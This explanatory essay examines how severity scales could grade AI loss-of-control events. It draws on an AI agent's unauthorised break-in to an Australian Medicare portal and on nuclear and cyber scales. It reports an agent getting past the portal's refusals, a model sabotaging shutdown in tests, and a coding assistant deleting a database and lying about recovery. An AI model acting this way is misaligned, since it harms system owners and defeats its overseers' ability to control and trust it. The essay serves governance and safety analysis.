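# Five-Level Severity Scales for AI Threats and the Point Beyond Which a System Cannot Be Safely Restored

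## What a severity scale measures

A severity scale is an ordered set of levels that shows how serious an event or threat is. Most of its users are people outside the technical field, such as ministers and emergency planners, who need to compare cases and know when to act. Governments already use such scales for terrorism and cyberattacks. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, proposed one for loss of control over AI systems. IST's scale marks the point beyond which nobody can return a system to a safe state without destructive measures.

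Such a scale would have to classify an event that happened in Australia four months later. Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) was researching medical spending for OpenAI when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament, describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had already tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At the Medicare portal, it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and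 read it back.

Government systems did not detect the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made it public two weeks later. The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives a provisional answer to how serious the break-in was and whether it could still be undone: the agent had opened non-public files, but investigators did not believe that it had reached personal information, and they had no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the government was taking the matter "very seriously" but called its impact "relatively minor", as quoted in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). These statements can both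 be true because how much damage the agent did and how worrying its conduct was are separate matters, though people often use "serious" without distinguishing them.

### Severity, likelihood and the words around them

Severity is how bad the consequences of an event are, or would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable the event is. Risk combines the two: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Name it to tame it*, its explainer on AI incident terms, treats risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. The simplest such function is a product:

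risk = probability × severity

Suppose one flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of exposing 1,000 patient records and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing 100,000. The expected loss is 100 records in both cases, so a pure risk measure ranks them equally, while a severity scale ranks the second far higher. Both rankings are valid, but an official who mistakes a severity level for a risk level will overrate rare disasters, and one who mistakes a risk level for a severity level will fail to plan for them.

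Likelihood is the harder of the two to estimate for AI agents, because developers run them so many times. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs. If each run carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a break-in, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one break-in in a billion runs would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. The rate is made up, and real runs are not independent, since many share the same model and flaws. Still, an agent that almost never breaks in on a single run may be likely to do so at least once in a year.

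A threat is a source of possible harm. In the Medicare case, the threat was an agent that could find a flaw in a server and was inclined to use it. A hazard is an event or condition that could lead to harm, and an incident is an event in which harm occurred. The OECD makes the same distinction between AI hazards and AI incidents. The harms it lists are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws that protect certain rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

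On that list, the Medicare breach looks more like a hazard than an incident. Nobody was hurt, no service stopped, and OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to personal data. A lawyer might still argue for "harm to property", because the agent wrote a file to a server it had no right to use. Other definitions would settle the question. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts both harmful and "near harm" events, while most policy definitions require harm that has already happened. The Australian government called the breach an "AI-driven cyber incident" in the title of the *Terms of Reference* for the official review, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This matches usage in cybersecurity, where unauthorised access is enough to count as an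 incident.

The Australian review has recommended that AI companies report safety incidents within fixed deadlines, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. If parliament adopts the recommendation and defines "incident" by the harm done, companies might not have to report a breach like this one.

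The OECD lists reversibility as a dimension of harm separate from severity, scale and the potential to recur, and these dimensions vary independently. For example, a hospital network failure that lasts a day is grave but mostly reversible. Nobody can undo the copying of a file of spending statistics, even though the harm is trivial.

### Harm scales, warning scales and capability thresholds

Three different instruments go by the name of severity level in AI policy, and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

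A harm scale grades the damage an event has done or could do. By number of people affected, the Medicare breach belongs at the bottom of any such scale. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) sets it beside earlier Australian breaches, including the 2024 cyberattack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, which exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration. The low grade rests partly on OpenAI's own account of what its agent touched, and a forensic investigation was still under way when Marles called the impact minor, but nothing in the later timeline contradicts him on the damage.

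A warning scale grades the signs that a worse event is coming, before most of the harm occurs. The number of records involved hardly matters on such a scale compared with the agent's conduct. In the Medicare breach, which may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, the agent found a way around the portal's refusals. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The MediSecure attack had many victims, but it was a familiar kind of cyberattack and gave officials little evidence about whether AI agents respect limits.

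IST proposes a warning scale that runs from a baseline of 0 to 5. It published the scale before the breach, so placing the breach on it requires interpretation. The breach is an isolated case on its own, but together with the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and others, which Information Age also mentions, it begins to look like a consistent pattern across several incidents. IST places such patterns at Level 3, "High". The breach involved a real server belonging to a government that had not agreed to any experiment. This weakens the case for classing it with laboratory findings, which IST grades much lower, even though the agent was internal and working on a research task.

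New facts can also change one grade without changing the other. In September Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared "entirely normal". According to the timeline published in December, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from that institute. The failed attempt doesn't add to the harm, but it does add to the warning, because the agent went looking for restricted data in two places that morning.

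A finding confined to the laboratory is Level 1 on the warning scale, however often the behaviour occurs. In tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the report that contains IST's scale. The sabotage caused no harm.

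A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires more safeguards. It grades the model whether or not anything has gone wrong. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a policy of this type; in September 2025 the company extended it to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The Medicare breach is poor evidence for this kind of grade because the portal was a legacy system, and breaking into it does not prove much skill. A developer would have to test the model on harder targets to find out how well it can hack. A model can also cross a threshold for hacking ability in testing and never break into anything.

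IST's labels make it hard to separate severity from risk and warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call their table a "risk schema", head its first column "severity level" and introduce the levels as "warning levels". "Warning" is accurate for the lower levels, whose criteria are about where AI systems have shown troubling behaviour and how often. Actual damage appears only near the top. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue for urgency by saying that even a five percent probability of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority. This is a claim about risk because it includes a likelihood, which no level of the table does.

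### What IST means by loss of control

The proposal grew out of a concern that members of IST's AI Risk Reduction working group, which brings together AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts, raised in April 2025. They told the institute that laboratories and researchers were focused on the details of loss of control while policymakers lacked a general idea of what it was. IST ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, to test that impression. One took place on 8 April 2025 alongside a symposium of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that participants played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory,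 then signs of foreign interference and vulnerable infrastructure. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such situations.

IST concluded that the gap was real. It published little evidence for this, only a participant's remark and the organisers' impressions, and no measure of what officials knew before or after. But the working group's practical questions did not depend on the size of the gap. Its members wanted to know whether warning shots had already occurred, how to tell them apart from noise, and how to communicate them. The February 2026 report drew on four closed-door discussions held between April and October 2025.

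Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" undesired and unintended outcomes. Prevention happens before an outcome, constraint while it is unfolding, and reversion afterwards.

Prevention failed twice in the Medicare case, first when OpenAI ran an agent without the usual safeguards and again when the portal's blocks failed to stop it.

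Constraining an outcome means limiting it once it has begun, for instance by ending the run or cutting the agent's network access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and distinguishes an agent's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, which are what people have authorised it to do. The agent at the portal had the affordance but not the permission, so constraining it would have required someone to remove the affordance. The published timeline shows nobody doing so, and nobody at OpenAI documented the breach until weeks later. The damage stayed small because the agent went no further. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the run if someone had been watching, but that ability is of little use when nobody notices what the agent is doing.

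Reverting an outcome means putting things back as they were. Services Australia could delete a test file and repair the flaw, but it could not take back the information that OpenAI's agent had read. Sometimes the people in charge do not know whether reversal is possible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions and created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the loss. It then falsely stated that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery.

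The definition leaves open whether loss of control requires all three abilities to fail or only one. If one is enough, the coding assistant and the Medicare agent both qualify, since prevention failed in each case. IST evidently means the stricter version, because it calls the state hypothetical and writes that hard evidence of AI's potential for it does not yet exist. On that reading, once an unwanted outcome has occurred, prevention has already failed, so loss of control depends on the other two abilities, to "constrain" and to "revert". A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is much broader, defining a "loss-of-control scenario" by a list of behaviours, any one of which is enough. The list includes subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, but also operating beyond the intended scope, which an AI system can do while people are still able to stop it.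 The Medicare breach would probably count as loss of control under the bill but not under IST's definition.

A second ambiguity, about what is being restored, affects the line that IST draws on its scale. In the summary of their report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write of reverting outcomes. A few pages later, the report describes an operator who is unable to "revert the system to a previous safe state", and the note on the line itself refers to systems that people cannot restore to safe states. "System" there may mean the AI system or whatever the AI system has damaged. When Marles said that "the system itself has not been in any way compromised", he meant Medicare. An OpenAI engineer who used the same words would more likely mean the model. Restoring one does not restore the other. The company with the deleted database could have switched off its coding assistant immediately and still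 had no data. A model that had copied itself to outside servers might leave every victim's computers working and still be beyond its developer's control.

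## How a graded scale is designed

A designer must first decide what the scale grades. It can grade harm done, warning signs or model ability, among other things. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sorts AI systems by the harm that people should expect from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft in November 2026 that grades jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards.

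The designer also has to decide what counts as one incident. Suppose Level 2 starts at 100 people affected, and ten related break-ins at a company each expose the records of 50 different people. Officials who count each break-in will record ten Level 1 incidents, while officials who count the whole campaign will record one Level 2 incident affecting 500 people. AI agents make this choice harder because many copies of one model can make the same mistake in the same week.

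### How many levels

Using five levels is mostly a convention. Common risk matrices have three, four or five levels on each axis, and AI scales count their levels differently. IST's five-level scale has six grades including its baseline of 0, while a draft scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July 2026 has five, numbered 0 to 4.

One way to choose the number of levels is to work backwards from the decisions they will inform. Caputo and colleagues attach a set of responses to every tier, and they think the number of tiers should depend on how much risk society will tolerate and where the risk comes from. Their example has four tiers, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". By this reasoning, a ministry that can only watch, investigate or intervene needs three levels to decide what to do, and any further levels would be for record-keeping.

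Research on questionnaires offers some experimental evidence about how many levels a scale should have. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Preston and Colman asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant on scales with between 2 and 11 points, and on one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and power to discriminate. Results improved up to about seven points, and beyond ten, people's answers tended to become less consistent from one occasion to the next. This favours five levels over three but gives no reason to stop at five. It is also weak evidence about severity scales, because people rating a shop or restaurant do not have to apply written criteria to an unfamiliar event.

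Agreement between raters matters more here, since a company and a regulator will often grade the same event separately. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of cases and use every level equally often. They would agree by chance on 33% of cases with three levels and 20% with five, so kappa is 0.55 on the three-level scale and 0.63 on the five-level scale.

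Real incidents are unlikely to spread so evenly across the levels, because most are minor. If two raters each put 90% of cases at the bottom level and the rest one level up, and they agree on 90% of cases overall, kappa is 0.44. They would agree on a third of the cases that either rater considered more serious. Anyone testing a severity scale should therefore report agreement on the serious cases separately. Anthropic's draft has worked examples but no test of agreement.

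### Boundaries and anchors

Harm from AI could range from one stolen record to mass death, and equal steps are poorly suited to such a wide range. A five-level scale that covered 1 to 100,000 victims in equal steps would put everything up to about 20,000 victims in Level 1. Designers can avoid this with logarithmic boundaries, where each level starts at a fixed multiple of the one before, such as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 victims. The international scale for nuclear events roughly follows this pattern. Anthropic also intends its levels to be exponential, with each step "several times more serious than the last", but does not specify the multiple.

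Wide bands also suit advanced AI because it has little history of failures from which to estimate probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers have such records. To allow for the lack of data, it asks assessors to estimate likelihood and severity within coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. An assessor may well be able to defend an estimate of "hundreds" of deaths but not one of "340". Assessors also write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

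A drawback of wide bands is that very different events share a level. With tenfold bands, an event with 1,000 victims gets the same grade as one with 9,999. If five levels have to cover everything from a single death to the death of all eight billion people alive, each level must span an even wider range, a factor of about 96 (the fifth root of eight billion). Level 2 would then run from roughly 96 deaths to roughly 9,100.

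More levels would narrow the bands but make raters disagree more often. Suppose two raters' estimates of the number of victims differ by a factor of three, which can easily happen while an investigation is incomplete. The table shows how often they would choose different levels on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000 victims.

| Number of levels | Largest difference within a level | Chance that the raters choose different levels |
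|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 46-fold | 29% |
| 5 | 10-fold | 48% |
| 10 | about 3-fold | 95% |

The last column excludes the top level and assumes that the lower estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within its level on a logarithmic scale. On these assumptions, ten levels are useless for comparing the two raters' grades. Five levels are a tolerable compromise because the raters differ about half the time, but never by more than one level. Better information about victims would make a finer scale workable.

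A boundary also needs an anchor, a concrete criterion or example that defines the level for raters. Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical anchors where risk models can supply them, stated as the percentage chance of a particular harm. As an illustration, they suggest that society might accept an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm, but reject a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Caputo and colleagues point out that AI companies currently make that decision in the absence of regulation.

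Numerical anchors are much harder to set for loss of control because the possible outcomes vary so widely. Where measurement is impossible, Caputo and colleagues recommend using scenarios. The top tier is a harmful scenario that plays out in full, and lower tiers are partial versions of it. A scenario might begin with an agent looking for restricted data, continue with a break-in, and end with the agent spreading to other systems and resisting removal. The Medicare agent went as far as the break-in. An official could have determined this from the agent's logs without waiting for a count of victims, which helps in an emergency. But raters will struggle to grade events that don't resemble the chosen scenarios. Where scenarios also fail, Caputo and colleagues fall back on grading the system's capabilities.

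### Combining several kinds of harm

Many events do more than one kind of harm, and the way a scale combines the scores can change which event ranks higher. For example, if a scheme scores physical, financial and privacy harm from 1 to 5, event A might score 5, 1 and 1 while event B scores 3, 3 and 3. Taking the mean ranks B higher (3 against 2.33), but taking the worst score ranks A higher (5 against 3).

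The two rules conflict because the mean relies on information that the levels do not contain. Severity levels are ordinal, which means they have an order but no defined distance between them. Level 5 is worse than Level 4, but the step between them need not equal the step from Level 1 to Level 2. Anyone who averages the scores assumes the steps are equal. If each level is instead ten times as bad as the last, the levels stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The mean is then 3,334 for A and 100 for B, so A also ranks higher by the mean.

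The plain mean ranks these two events wrongly even when the multiple is far below ten. If each level is r times as bad as the one below, A's total harm is r⁴ + 2 and B's is 3r². The difference is (r² − 1)(r² − 2), so A is more harmful than B whenever r is greater than √2, or about 1.41. A designer who uses logarithmic boundaries almost certainly intends larger steps than that.

Weighting the scores does not solve the problem, because the choice of weights can decide which of the two ranks higher. A weight of 60% on physical harm and 20% on each of the others would raise A's mean to 3.4 and leave B's at 3. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, draws on the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard to argue that both scores and weights can be highly subjective.

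The worst-score rule needs only the order of the levels, but it has drawbacks. It gives 5, 1, 1 the same grade as 5, 5, 5. It also requires the levels to match across kinds of harm, so someone has to decide which privacy breach is as bad as a given number of injuries. The median also needs only the order of the levels, and it ranks B above A, by 3 to 1. For a public severity scale, the worst score is the better choice, because a disaster that kills thousands should not get a lower grade for causing no financial harm. Publishing the separate scores next to the overall grade would recover most of the information the rule discards.

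Adding scores can be legitimate when the quantities behind them multiply. If each extra point on two scales stands for a tenfold increase, the scores work like logarithms, so adding them multiplies the quantities. Likelihood and severity multiply to give expected harm, so adding their scores is reasonable in principle. Different kinds of harm from one event do not multiply, so this reasoning does not justify the mean of A or B.

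### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that converts a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority, often a colour from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that many organisations had adopted them although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. His mathematical analysis found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. They can give the same rating to very different risks, or even rate the smaller of two risks higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones tend to be severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks may well follow that pattern, with many small failures and a remote chance of catastrophe.

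Rounding alone can cause a reversal, in which a matrix ranks the smaller of two risks higher. One example is a matrix that uses tenfold bands on both axes and adds the two scores. Probabilities from 1% to 10% score 2, higher ones score 3, and 10 to 100 deaths score 2. A hazard with a 9% chance of killing 90 people scores 4 and has an expected toll of 8.1 deaths. A hazard with an 11% chance of killing 11 people scores 5 and has an expected toll of 1.2. The matrix ranks the second hazard higher even though the first has almost seven times the expected toll. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reworks a similar reversal that Cox described, involving two leakage hazards and a matrix from a US military standard.

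Cox also worked out when a matrix would agree with a quantitative ranking, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the result for project managers. One condition is that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. If the lowest probability band starts at zero, each of its cells contains risks close to zero, however bad the outcome. Under this condition, none of those cells can be red, so a rare catastrophe can never receive the top priority.

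Practitioners have replied that people do not use matrices this way. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that biased or inexperienced users can get misleading ratings from matrices, but he says that they help keep a workshop on track and lead to discussion that is sometimes worth more than the rating. In a second article, Talbot agrees with most of the critics' findings but objects to their scope. He argues that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs does not show how matrices perform in the real world, just as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose does not show how patients take it.

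This is a fair defence of matrices for running meetings, but it does not address Cox's mathematics, and Talbot's experience is not a controlled comparison of decisions made with and without a matrix. The information company Wolters Kluwer instead recommends that people stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and spend the time mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical controls work.

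A pure severity scale avoids part of the criticism because it has only one axis, so it cannot produce the reversals that come from combining two. Very different events can still share a level, and raters still have to interpret uncertain consequences. An official who ranks threats by combining their severity level with a rough likelihood is using a risk matrix, even if no one draws the table.

### When the baseline moves

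The Frontier Model Forum's draft combines severity and likelihood on purpose. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0, on which the Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and which it advised people not to rely on in the meantime. A rater gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
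| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated categories of task |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

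The first two components describe severity and the other two describe likelihood. The rater adds the severity and likelihood results to reach a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Under the simpler rule in Anthropic's draft, the rater assigns the bottom level if capability gain is zero and otherwise adds up all four scores.

Cox's objection applies to the sum. A technique scored 3, 3, 0, 0 and one scored 1, 1, 2, 2 both total 6 before any floor or ceiling takes effect. The first is grave, but hardly anyone could find or use it, while the second is mild and within many people's reach. A government planning for the worst case and a company deciding what to fix this week would rank them differently, so both would need to see the four component scores as well as the final rating.

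More unusually, raters measure capability gain against whatever is already available. As models and tools improve, this baseline rises, so a score of zero in 2028 will probably not mean what it meant in 2026. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds a famous software flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the result would have received a severe grade. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A score of zero means that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with a jailbreak, which may still be harmful.

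A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere achieves little. But it is a misleading record of danger over time. Suppose each new release adds 10% to what attackers can already do, and raters consider 10% a small gain. After 24 releases, attackers can do almost ten times as much (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8), yet no release has scored above "small".

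The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and described two approaches that developers take when they set safety thresholds. They can hold models to a standard from a fixed date, or they can consider only the risk that a new model adds. In time, every new model may exceed a fixed standard, and the grade will no longer separate one from another. Raters could limit both this problem and the drift of a moving baseline by recording the date and the baseline with each score, and by regrading a few old cases every year. A harm scale needs a moving baseline less, because a death is equally bad in 2026 and 2028.

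### Who rates, and when

The people who know most about an AI incident often have an interest in its grade, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, lists several uses of matrix ratings in workplace safety, including justifying a proposal and showing that a control has reduced a risk. A rater who wants the proposal funded, or who installed the control, has a reason to prefer a particular grade. Having two raters grade separately before comparing results offers some protection, provided that at least one of them does not answer to the developer.

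Developers also lack some of the facts they need to judge how dangerous a model is. Caputo and colleagues point out that the danger depends on who might misuse the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. They suggest that bodies such as government AI security institutes supply that information, while companies test what their models can do. They also want companies to classify each system repeatedly, starting before training with an estimate of its abilities and continuing after release.

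An incident needs repeated grading because the facts arrive late, as they did after the Medicare breach. A scale that requires complete facts is no use in an emergency, so the first grade has to be provisional.

The scale also needs a rule for changing a grade. Anthropic's draft lets raters raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated one but never lower it. This guards against pressure to play down a finding, and it makes sense for a technique that raters can test again. The same rule would work badly for incidents if officials treated the first grade as a floor, because early reports can overstate or understate the damage, and every false alarm would keep its original level. An incident scale should let raters move a grade in either direction, as long as they publish the date and the new evidence each time.

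## What nuclear, cyber, asteroid and terrorism scales show

In April 2011, a month after the tsunami, Japan's nuclear regulator had to publicly raise its severity rating for the Fukushima accident from Level 5 to Level 7. The scale it used dates from 1990. Astronomers have since adopted a scale for asteroids, and the US government has built one for terrorist threats and another for cyberattacks. All four went into everyday use, and their users discovered where they fail.

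### The nuclear scale and Fukushima

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is used to tell the public how serious a nuclear event is. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it after accidents in the 1980s drew international media attention. Its seven levels are divided into "incidents" (Levels 1 to 3) and "accidents" (Levels 4 to 7), and events without safety significance are rated Level 0. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User’s Manual* (2009), each level is intended to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation is Level 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is Level 5, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster is Level 7.

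Raters consider three areas. "People and the environment" covers radiation doses and releases. "Radiological barriers and controls" covers damage inside a facility, such as a reactor core that melts but stays within its containment. "Defence in depth" covers safety measures that failed without actual consequences. Under the worst-score rule, the highest of the three results becomes the rating.

For large accidents, raters start from the amount of radioactive material that escaped rather than the doses people received. A prompt evacuation keeps doses low, so a rating based on doses would make a disaster look minor. Raters express the release in terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131, where one terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. They multiply the activity of each other isotope by a conversion factor, such as 40 for caesium-137 or 10,000 for plutonium-239, and add up the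 results.

| Level | Name | Approximate release, in TBq of iodine-131 or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to 500 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500 to 5,000 |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| 7 | Major accident | Above 50,000 |

With bands this wide, an event can be rated even when the size of the release is quite uncertain. One of the IAEA's worked examples is a reactor fire that released 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137. Together these are equivalent to 1,300 to 2,300 TBq of iodine-131, and that whole range falls within Level 5.

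Most nuclear events harm nobody, so a scale based only on actual consequences would rate them all zero. The IAEA added defence in depth as a criterion so that raters could distinguish a trivial fault from a near disaster. At many facilities, raters consider how bad the event would have been if every safety measure had failed, and how many independent measures were still working. They can add a level if one cause disabled several safeguards, or if the event exposed bad procedures or a poor safety culture. An event with no actual consequences cannot be rated above Level 3, no matter how close it came to disaster.

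At Fukushima, officials had to apply the scale while radioactive material was still escaping. They made eight separate ratings for two neighbouring plants in the days after the tsunami, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011). By 18 March they had rated three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant as separate Level 5 events and a fourth as Level 3. The regulator then combined the three Level 5 accidents into one event and gave it a provisional Level 7 rating, as NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* describes.

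The regulator had re-estimated the release at 130,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 6,100 TBq of caesium-137, figures that the European Nuclear Society also reported. With the factor of 40, the caesium counts as 244,000 TBq, which brings the total to 374,000 TBq, more than seven times the boundary for Level 7. Combining the reactors could not have reached Level 7 without the new estimate, because three releases at the top of Level 5 add up to only 15,000 TBq, which is Level 6.

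Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributed the higher rating to new data on the release. The plant had not got worse. On the day of the re-rating, the IAEA (2011) saw early signs of recovery in the plant's electrical power and instruments. A Reuters report on Ynet explained that the rating reflected the initial severity of the crisis and that radiation levels had since dropped dramatically. Anyone who read the new rating as a measure of that day's danger would have wrongly concluded that the danger was rising.

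This lag follows from the rules. When a large release is possible but has not happened, the IAEA expects raters to base the provisional level on what has occurred so far. This avoids rating disasters that never happen, but it makes the rating a poor guide to what to do next. The IAEA's *The INES Scale* says governments should not base emergency decisions on the ratings, because those decisions depend on factors the ratings leave out, such as weather and population density. Before Japan raised the Fukushima accident to Level 7, the government had announced plans to extend the evacuation to some communities more than 20 kilometres from the plant, according to Digges (2011) in *Japan raises Fukushima Daiichi accident to highest rating on international scale*.

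The top level also has no upper limit. In *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), Japan's industry ministry (METI) put the Fukushima release at about 10% of Chernobyl's. Lower on the scale, a tenfold difference separates one level from the next. If the scale continued past 7 in the same way, Fukushima would stay at Level 7 and Chernobyl, at roughly 3.7 million TBq, would be Level 8. Because the scale stops at 7, news reports could present the two accidents as equals.

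Almost 80 IAEA member states have appointed national officers for the scale, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. One reason so many take part is probably that they take on few obligations. Each country decides whether and when to publish a rating, and taking part creates no formal duty to report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require plant operators to use the scale, but the NRC itself sends ratings to the IAEA. Because publication is voluntary, some countries publish minor events that others would not, so ratings are not a reliable way to compare countries.

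### The US cyber schema

Agencies within one government can also disagree about what is serious. In July 2016 the White House published the Cyber Incident Severity Schema with a presidential directive on responding to cyberattacks. In *No, the White House Did Not Create a Color Coded Alert System*, Knake recalled from his time in government that a breaking headline could send an agency head "into a tailspin", while specialists who dealt with attacks every day could become too used to them to react quickly. He thought a simple level was common sense when a dozen or more agencies had to work from the same assessment.

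The schema has a baseline and five levels. The table draws on the summaries in AMU Edge's *White House releases new Cyber Incident Severity Schema* and on the wording that Risk and Resilience Hub quotes for the lowest and highest levels.

| Level | Effect on public health or safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of consequence, or the report is unsubstantiated |
| 1 | Unlikely |
| 2 | Possible |
| 3 | Likely to be demonstrable |
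| 4 | Likely to be significant |
| 5 | Imminent threat to lives, wide-scale critical infrastructure or the stability of the national government |

Raters also consider national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence. Levels 1 to 3 differ mainly in how likely an effect is, while Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in how large it would be. The scale therefore has no obvious place for an intrusion with a small chance of blacking out a whole region. It would fit Level 1 because it is unlikely to affect anyone, but the effect would be grave.

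The most important line is between Levels 2 and 3, because under the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016), an incident at Level 3 or above is "significant" and special coordination procedures apply. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) names a lead agency for each task: the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, for investigating the attack; the Department of Homeland Security for technical help to victims; and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence work. These agencies meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which senior national security committees can order and any two of the agencies regularly involved can request. The group doesn't change anyone's legal authority, and each agency keeps control of its own resources. Regulators in different countries could likewise use shared AI severity terms to decide when to work together, while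 existing law still determines what each may do.

Few incidents should reach Level 3. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from the University of Maryland, examined survey data on attacks that flood a service with traffic and found that fewer than 1% of victims suffered the worst outcome, a complete failure of transactions lasting days or weeks. Harm other than disruption can also count toward Level 3. A specialist quoted in Federal Times' *White House issues cyber response policy* thought the theft and leak of Democratic National Committee emails would probably be Level 3. The argument for that grade has to rest on harm to something like public confidence, which is much harder to measure than lost transactions.

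Timothy Edgar of Brown University told a reporter that sorting cyber incidents into levels was "of limited use", because each is unique and nobody should spend time deciding whether one is a three or a five. An official defending the schema told The Christian Science Monitor it was a framework for judging what resources a response needs, and expected assessments to evolve as the government learned more. Edgar has a point about threes and fives, since both get the special procedures, but whether an incident is a two or a three is worth arguing about because a two doesn't get them.

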